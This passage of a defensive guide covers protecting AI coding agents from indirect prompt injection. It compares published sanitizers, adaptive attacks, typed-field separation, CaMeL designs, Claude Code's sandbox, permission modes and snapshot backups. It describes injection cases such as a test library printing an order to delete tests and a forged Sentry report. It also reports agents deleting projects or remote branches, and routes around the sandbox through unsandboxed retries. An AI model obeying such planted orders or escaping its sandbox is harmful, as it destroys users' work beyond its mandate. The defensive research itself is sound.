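All four were tested on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent and the same type of attack. The PromptArmor figures come from a version that Wang and colleagues built themselves because PromptArmor's developers had not released the code.

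| Sanitizer | Attack success, without and with it | Tasks completed when nobody attacks, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 42.2%, 2.5% | 81.4%, 72.2% |
| CommandSans, later version | 34.7%, 3.5% | 69.1%, 77.3% |
| DataFilter | 42.2%, 0.2% | 81.4%, 79.4% |
| Tool-output firewall | 57.7%, 0% | 83.0%, 74.1% |

The undefended success rate ranges from 34.7% to 57.7% for nominally the same model and attack, so small differences between the sanitizers mean little. A gap of a few points in the task completion rate could also be chance, since there are only 97 tasks, and CommandSans probably didn't make the agent better at its work. Bhagwatkar and colleagues looked at nine tasks that the agent failed more often with the firewall. In seven, the firewall had kept the necessary information and the agent had made a mistake. In the other two, the firewall had removed something the agent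 needed.

The running costs are small. Wang and colleagues estimate that DataFilter adds less than $0.0005 and 0.6 seconds to a task.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models follow fewer injected instructions, so a sanitizer has fewer to block. In the Trajectory Labs tests, Anthropic's models followed almost no injected instructions even in bypass mode, although GPT-5.6 Sol still followed many.

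Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that their own 0% attack success rate doesn't prove security, because the benchmarks are too easy and sometimes faulty. Agent Security Bench, for example, forced the attacker's tools on the agent and counted their use as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, the success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3% without any defense.

### What sanitizers miss in code

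AgentDojo has no programming tasks, and the little evidence on code is discouraging. Das and colleagues also tested CommandSans on questions about emails and about code. Attack success fell from 68.5% to 5.5% for email, but only from 35.5% to 35.0% for code. The later version lowered it to 33.0%. They found that CommandSans had neutralized the instructions but left the accompanying malicious code.

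Planted advice could be just as hard to remove. In agentjacking, the fake Sentry report imitated Sentry's own guidance on fixing an error. CommandSans might classify the fake guidance as addressed to the developer and leave it in. DataFilter might keep it as relevant, because the developer did ask the agent to fix the error. *PARSE* (2026) hypothesizes that CommandSans might misclassify legal uses of "shall" in professional documents as commands, though Das and colleagues found no significant loss of usefulness on their benchmarks. *PARSE* also notes that nobody has tested CommandSans on attacks written in a field's own style.

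A stricter sanitizer could delete every command, but programmers need many of them. Wang and colleagues trained a filter that did not receive the user's request. It stopped every attack in AgentDojo's standard set by discarding anything that resembled an instruction, including harmless to-do items. A coding agent behind such a filter might lose the installation steps in a project's documentation or the steps for reproducing a bug.

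Sanitizers are also unsuitable for the developer's own Telegram messages. CommandSans removes instructions to an AI, so it would remove "Delete the old build folder." She has to rely on the sender check for those messages and use a sanitizer only on alerts, tool results and perhaps text she forwards.

jqwik's order should have been an easy case. It was addressed to an AI and had nothing to do with running tests, so any of the four sanitizers could probably have deleted it and kept the results.

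### When attackers adapt

The results so far come from fixed attacks, which were written without regard to the defense being tested. Wang and colleagues also ran a strong automated attack that adapts to each defense. The table compares its results on AgentDojo with those of the most successful of four fixed attacks.

| Defense | Attack success, fixed attacks | Attack success, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
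| None | 42.5% | 100% |
| Delimiters | 32.1% | 99% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21.8% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 35.7% | 94% |
| PromptArmor | 2.5% | 93% |
| DataFilter | 1.2% | 83% |

DataFilter prevents nearly all the fixed attacks but only about one in six of the adaptive ones. In the adaptive test, the attacker knows the system and its defenses, an assumption Wang and colleagues call unrealistic but useful as a worst case. But they have released DataFilter publicly, so an attacker who suspects a developer uses it can practice on a copy.

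Shi and colleagues described PromptArmor as robust to adaptive attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' results also contradict this. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, their attacks succeeded 75.5% of the time against PromptArmor and 30.0% against their own firewall. They designed both the firewall and the attacks, so the comparison may favor the firewall, but even its 30.0% is far above the 0% attack success rate it had on the standard benchmark.

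Human attackers have done less well than automated ones. Das and colleagues invited experts to attack a simple email agent and gave them everything except the trained model's weights. Their attacks succeeded 34.4% of the time without a defense and 2.8% with CommandSans. The team reports 1.7% for a retrained version, but the experts had designed their attacks against the old one. Wang and colleagues' own handwritten attacks on DataFilter succeeded at most 1% of the time. OpenAI's tests on GPT-5.1 showed a similar gap between human and automated attackers.

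A sanitizer is therefore a reasonable defense against someone who sends the same hostile text to thousands of projects, as jqwik did, but a much weaker one against a capable attacker who targets a particular developer.

### Passing on only typed fields

The most reliable method does not try to recognize attacks. A program extracts the few facts the agent needs and discards the original text.

In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) use a model to choose what to extract from tool results. Before each tool call, the model outputs a description of the expected data, its format, and its limits, such as an age between 0 and 120. A model then extracts only matching data from the result. For tasks that need a long passage, a second check gives the text to a model and tests whether it triggers a tool call. If it does, the model removes the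 part responsible.

The combination reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's strongest attack on Qwen3 32B from 29.8% to 0.1%. But it also reduced the share of tasks completed without an attack from 83.5% to 45.4%, partly because the second check removed harmless information. That check seems particularly unsuitable for coding, where a failed test is supposed to make the agent open files and run commands.

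Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter design in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. One model reads the outside text and another acts, a separation that is also a way to limit damage. The acting model receives only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. A number or a "yes" can't contain an order, and an attacker can't add an entry to the list. They also limit how many values the reading model can pass on, since a long enough series of numbers could encode a sentence.

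In the bug-fixing example, the acting model receives the file, the line number and the type of bug, but not the bug report itself. Attack success fell to zero in this example and in two others, a shopping agent and a calendar agent. Passing only fixed fields is the nearest equivalent to a parameterized query, and it works because the program no longer passes on natural language. The acting model loses any information in the report that doesn't fit a field, such as the reporter's explanation of what went wrong.

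The guarantee covers instructions but not false information, which Jacob and colleagues exclude from their definition of prompt injection. Yu and colleagues give the example of a payment that goes to an attacker because a tool result contains a false but correctly formatted email address. For a coding agent, a field that names a folder to clean up would be dangerous. A stranger who can influence that value can choose what the agent deletes without writing any instruction, so a developer should leave such fields out.

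Four counts would be enough to report the outcome of a jqwik test run: how many tests ran, failed, stopped with an error or were skipped. An agent that receives only these counts won't see jqwik's order to delete the tests, however it is worded. The developer could add the names of the failed tests, taken from a list of those already in the project, so that the agent can repair a failure. The agent would still lack the error messages, which often explain a failure best but can contain any text, including instructions.

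The agent must also have no other way to read the output. *SkillShield* points out that an input filter protects only the channels where it is installed. An agent with a shell can run the tests itself or open the log, and has good reason to when four numbers don't explain a failure.

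## How can the damage be limited if the agent is fooled?

An agent that follows an injected instruction can destroy only what its commands and credentials can reach. If it works in a virtual machine that holds only a copy of the project, and a system outside its control takes hourly snapshots, a deletion loses at most about an hour of work. Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not provide this protection by itself, because commands run inside it can delete the whole project.

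### What Claude Code's sandbox leaves exposed

Anthropic's sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the working directory, a temporary folder and any folders the developer has added. The operating system therefore blocks an injected command from deleting a neighboring project, however the command is written.

The current project is inside the sandbox boundary, though, and Anthropic warns that "sandboxed commands can still delete your working directory". The sandbox protects the hooks and configuration in the .git folder but leaves the stored history writable, because Git could not save commits otherwise. One command could therefore delete both the files and their local history.

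The sandbox can also remove a confirmation prompt the developer would otherwise see. Once she turns it on, Claude Code by default approves most sandboxed commands automatically, even in Manual mode. A command that deletes a project subfolder then runs without her confirmation, unless she chooses the setting that keeps the regular prompts.

When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. In Manual and accept-edits modes, Claude Code asks the developer. In auto mode the classifier decides, and in bypass mode the command runs without approval. An allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry. A developer who combines bypass mode with the sandbox may believe that her other projects are safe, but a retry outside the sandbox could delete them.

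Setting `sandbox.allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false stops Claude Code from retrying failed commands outside the sandbox. Users should also set `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to true, because Claude Code otherwise runs commands without a sandbox when the sandbox can't start.

Even with these settings, the sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it, so a database tool connected over MCP can delete records regardless of the sandbox's restrictions. The sandbox is off by default and does not run on native Windows, so it was probably unavailable to the developer who lost 48,000 files through Windows junctions.

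### User accounts, containers and virtual machines

A developer can limit the damage by running the agent under a separate user account on her computer. Every program the agent starts then runs under that account too, so the operating system stops the agent and those programs from changing files that only her account may write. The agent still needs write access to the project, so files there remain at risk.

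A container gives the agent a separate view of the file system, while a virtual machine also has its own operating system kernel. The damage from a deletion depends mostly on which files the developer puts inside. Many container setups mount the project folder from the developer's disk, and Anthropic cautions that the agent can still modify code in a writable mount. If the container holds its own clone of the repository instead, a deletion affects only the clone.

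| Barrier | What it encloses | What an injected order can still delete |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's sandbox | Shell commands | The project, its local Git history, and anything the file tools or MCP servers can change |
| Separate user account | Every program the agent starts | Any file the account may change, including the project |
| Container with the project mounted | The whole agent | The developer's real project files |
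| Container or virtual machine with its own clone | The whole agent | The clone |
| Anthropic's cloud sessions | The whole agent, on Anthropic's machines | The session's copy, and whatever its GitHub access allows it to change |

These barriers don't limit what the agent can do with credentials stored inside them. If the virtual machine holds a login with permission to delete the production database, the agent can use it to do so.

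Anthropic considers the built-in sandbox insufficient for fully unattended runs. It tells users to run bypass mode only inside a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime, a separate program that encloses all of Claude Code. Willison prefers sandboxes that run on somebody else's computer. He calls file access the easy half of sandboxing and network access the hard half, so protecting local files is the easier part.

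### Deny rules and don't-ask mode

Deny rules apply even in bypass mode, but a rule against one command leaves the agent other ways to delete a file. The best evidence comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 52 of them, a filter judged a command by its text and missed its effect. In 77, the harness restricted its built-in file tools but not the shell.

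Don't-ask mode allows only read-only actions and those the developer has approved in advance, so she doesn't have to list every dangerous command. Claude Code also blocks the agent from asking her questions, so the session never waits for an answer. This suits an agent that handles alerts overnight.

The sandbox's automatic approval works independently of most permission modes, and Anthropic does not list don't-ask mode among the exceptions. A developer who wants only her approved commands to run must therefore turn automatic approval off.

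A harmless-looking entry on the list can also allow a great deal. An agent that may edit test files and run the test suite can write any code into a test and then run it. Don't-ask mode therefore needs a sandbox, even when the list contains only a test command.

### One model reads and another acts

Splitting the agent into two models can stop an injected instruction before it causes a tool call. In the bug-fixing agent built by Jacob and colleagues, one model reads the bug report and passes typed fields, instead of the report itself, to a second model that takes the actions.

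The reading model has a shell because it has to explore the code to find the bug. But it works on its own copy of the repository, and the acting model starts from a clean one, so an injected deletion would ruin only a disposable copy. A planning model that never receives the report writes three repair plans. A judge that has read the report picks one and can return only the plan's number.

On 180 real bugs, with GPT-5.2, injections succeeded 98.9% of the time against an ordinary agent and never against the split agent. However, the split agent fixed only 45.0% of the bugs, about a third fewer than the ordinary agent's 68.3%. Splitting the shopping and calendar agents didn't reduce their performance, probably because their tasks depend less on explanations that don't fit into fields.

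CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, uses a program instead of typed fields to keep the two models apart. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026), it works in four steps:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It does this before any outside text arrives.
2. When the program needs a fact from an outside text, a second model without tools extracts it.
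3. The software running the program stores the fact in a variable, labeled with its source and with who may read it. The planning model never receives the contents.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

If the program is fixed before the agent reads a crash report, an instruction in the report can change the value of a variable but can't add a step to the program. A developer could also write a policy that refuses any deletion whose path came from outside text. This would block deletions based on a false but correctly formatted folder name, which typed fields would let through.

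*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark "while maintaining comparable task performance". Later tests found a greater loss of task performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues applied CaMeL to teams in which one agent delegates work to others, and made 949 injection attempts against each of five models.

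| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

In every attack that still succeeded against CaMeL, one agent correctly treated a text as data but then pasted it into its instructions to a second agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues propose a successor, Multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data separately and rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool.

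On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. If the benchmark's attacks are the only threat, the added protection isn't worth this loss for the strongest models, because they already resisted nearly all of those attacks. But Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the attacks may have been weak, which could explain why none succeeded against GPT-5.5. CaMeL is more useful against an attacker who adapts, because its protection does not depend on recognizing an attack.

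CaMeLoT, another successor, checks the whole program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of every path it could take, and a standard verification tool then tests each path against the rules. A rule can therefore concern the order of events. "Take a snapshot before deleting anything", for example, could be written as

A[¬delete U snapshot]

This means that on every path (A), no deletion happens until (U) a snapshot has been taken. The original CaMeL evaluates its policies one tool call at a time, so it might carry out part of a plan before refusing the deletion. CaMeLoT rejects the plan before running it and prompts the planning model for a better one. Because it simplifies loops, it can also reject some safe plans.

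None of these CaMeL tests involved repairing code, where a plan written in advance is least practical because a programmer usually decides what to try next after reading why the last test failed. Computer-use agents, which work by looking at a screen, have a similar difficulty. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model wrote branches for everything that might appear on the screen. The resulting agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the strongest ordinary ones. An attacker could also show false information that sent the agent down a harmful branch. For example, if one branch deletes a folder when a log shows a full disk, an attacker could trigger the deletion by forging the log.

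### What can be restored

Git can restore committed work if the repository's history survives. It can't restore changes made since the last commit or untracked files, such as local settings that developers often keep out of Git on purpose.

Permanent loss is common in reported cases. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, 23% of cases ended in total loss of the affected data and 17% in partial loss, such as losing uncommitted work. Another 29% took substantial effort to fix, and 31% were easy to fix. People are more likely to report a disaster than a mistake they fixed in a minute, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower.

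Claude Code's checkpoints don't cover shell commands, so they can't undo the most likely kind of deletion. Anthropic also says that rewinding usually doesn't restore edits made by subagents and that it skips files that are symbolic or hard links. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent whose basic undo log has the same gap as Claude Code's. OpenDev therefore also takes Git snapshots, which it keeps separate from the developer's own Git history, and compares the project with them to find and restore changed files.

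Zhong and colleagues went further with YoloFS, a Linux file system that keeps all of an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents detected and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent treated the changes as part of the task, but the user could still reject them. An injected deletion would probably resemble those three, since a fooled agent treats the injected instruction as part of its task. The user would then have to notice the missing files during the review, but would make one decision about the result instead of dozens about commands.

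A backup helps only if the agent can't delete it too. Anthropic reports an incident in which an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches from a remote repository. So a copy on GitHub is not a safe backup if the agent's login can delete branches or overwrite history. The same applies to a connected external disk and to cloud storage whose key is on the developer's machine. The instructions planted in Amazon Q's extension told the agent to look for cloud accounts with keys stored there.

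The safest arrangement is for a separate machine to log in to the agent's machine and copy the files, so that the agent's machine has no login for the backup. Alternatively, the storage service can let the agent's machine add copies but never change or remove old ones.

### A configuration for build alerts

Suppose a developer wants an agent to repair failed builds overnight. The build service posts alerts to a chat, and the agent receives them through a channel. The following setup assumes that one of those alerts, or the log behind it, will eventually fool the agent.

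| Part | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | A virtual machine with its own clone of the project | The agent can't reach her working files |
| Credentials | A login for the model, and a token that can only read the repository and build logs | The agent can't delete remote branches, databases or cloud storage |
| Channel | Accept only the build service's account ID, and pass on only the run number and a status from a fixed list | Strangers can't write to the agent in the chat |
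| Permissions | Don't-ask mode, with approval for editing project files, fetching logs, running the tests, committing and replying | Claude Code refuses everything else without waiting |
| Sandbox | On, with automatic approval and unsandboxed retries off, and no start without it | Test code can't change the rest of the virtual machine |
| Results | She fetches the agent's commits and reviews them before running them | The agent never needs permission to push |
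| Backup | The host computer takes a snapshot of the virtual machine every hour and keeps it for 30 days | The agent has no login for the host |

The log is the weak point because the agent has to read it to repair the build. If a library prints an order to delete all the tests, as jqwik did, and the agent obeys, Claude Code blocks the removal command because it is not on the approved list. The agent could still empty the test files with the editing tool, or change a test so that running the suite deletes the project. The damage is limited to the clone, which the developer restores from a snapshot.

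The largest loss depends on the time between snapshots, T, and the time a snapshot takes to become safe from the agent, c. In the worst case, the deletion happens just before the latest snapshot is complete, so she has to use the one before it. If k snapshots in a row have also failed, the largest loss is

(k + 1)T + c

With hourly snapshots that take five minutes, at most 65 minutes of work can be lost. If one snapshot has failed unnoticed, the limit is 125 minutes, so the user should set an alarm for failed snapshots. In this setup, only the agent's work can be lost, because the user's own files are on another computer. If the agent worked directly on her files and a separate machine copied them every hour, the same limit would apply to her own work, including files that Git doesn't track.

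Snapshots limit the damage only if the user notices the deletion while a good snapshot still exists. Zhong and colleagues found that, in cases where the time of discovery was known, about 10% of users discovered the harm only later. Overwritten files are harder to spot than missing ones and were slightly more common in the reports, at 44% against 39%. If the agent damages a file on Monday and she finds out on Friday, she can recover Monday's version but must redo or merge her later changes. She can recover that version only until the snapshot's 30 days run out.

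### Setup and lost convenience

Anthropic describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because every new capability needs configuring. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and most database drivers can't connect from it even to an approved address. On macOS, Git can't reach a remote over SSH from inside the sandbox. The developer can exempt individual commands, but those then run with all the access of the account that started Claude Code.

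Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests to rerun commands outside the sandbox push users to disable it. The configuration above produces no such requests, so the drawback is unfinished work instead. If a repair needs a new package, Claude Code refuses to install it, and the build is still broken in the morning.

She also can't text this agent "delete the old build folder", because the channel accepts only build alerts and the removal command isn't approved. For jobs like that, she needs a separate session with broader permissions, preferably one she uses while at her desk.

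A developer who finds all this too much trouble should start with the hourly snapshots. They don't change how the agent works, and they cover accidents that involve no attacker. She would still lose up to an hour of work, plus the time to restore the files, and snapshots of her own computer would not bring back a cloud database that the agent had deleted.
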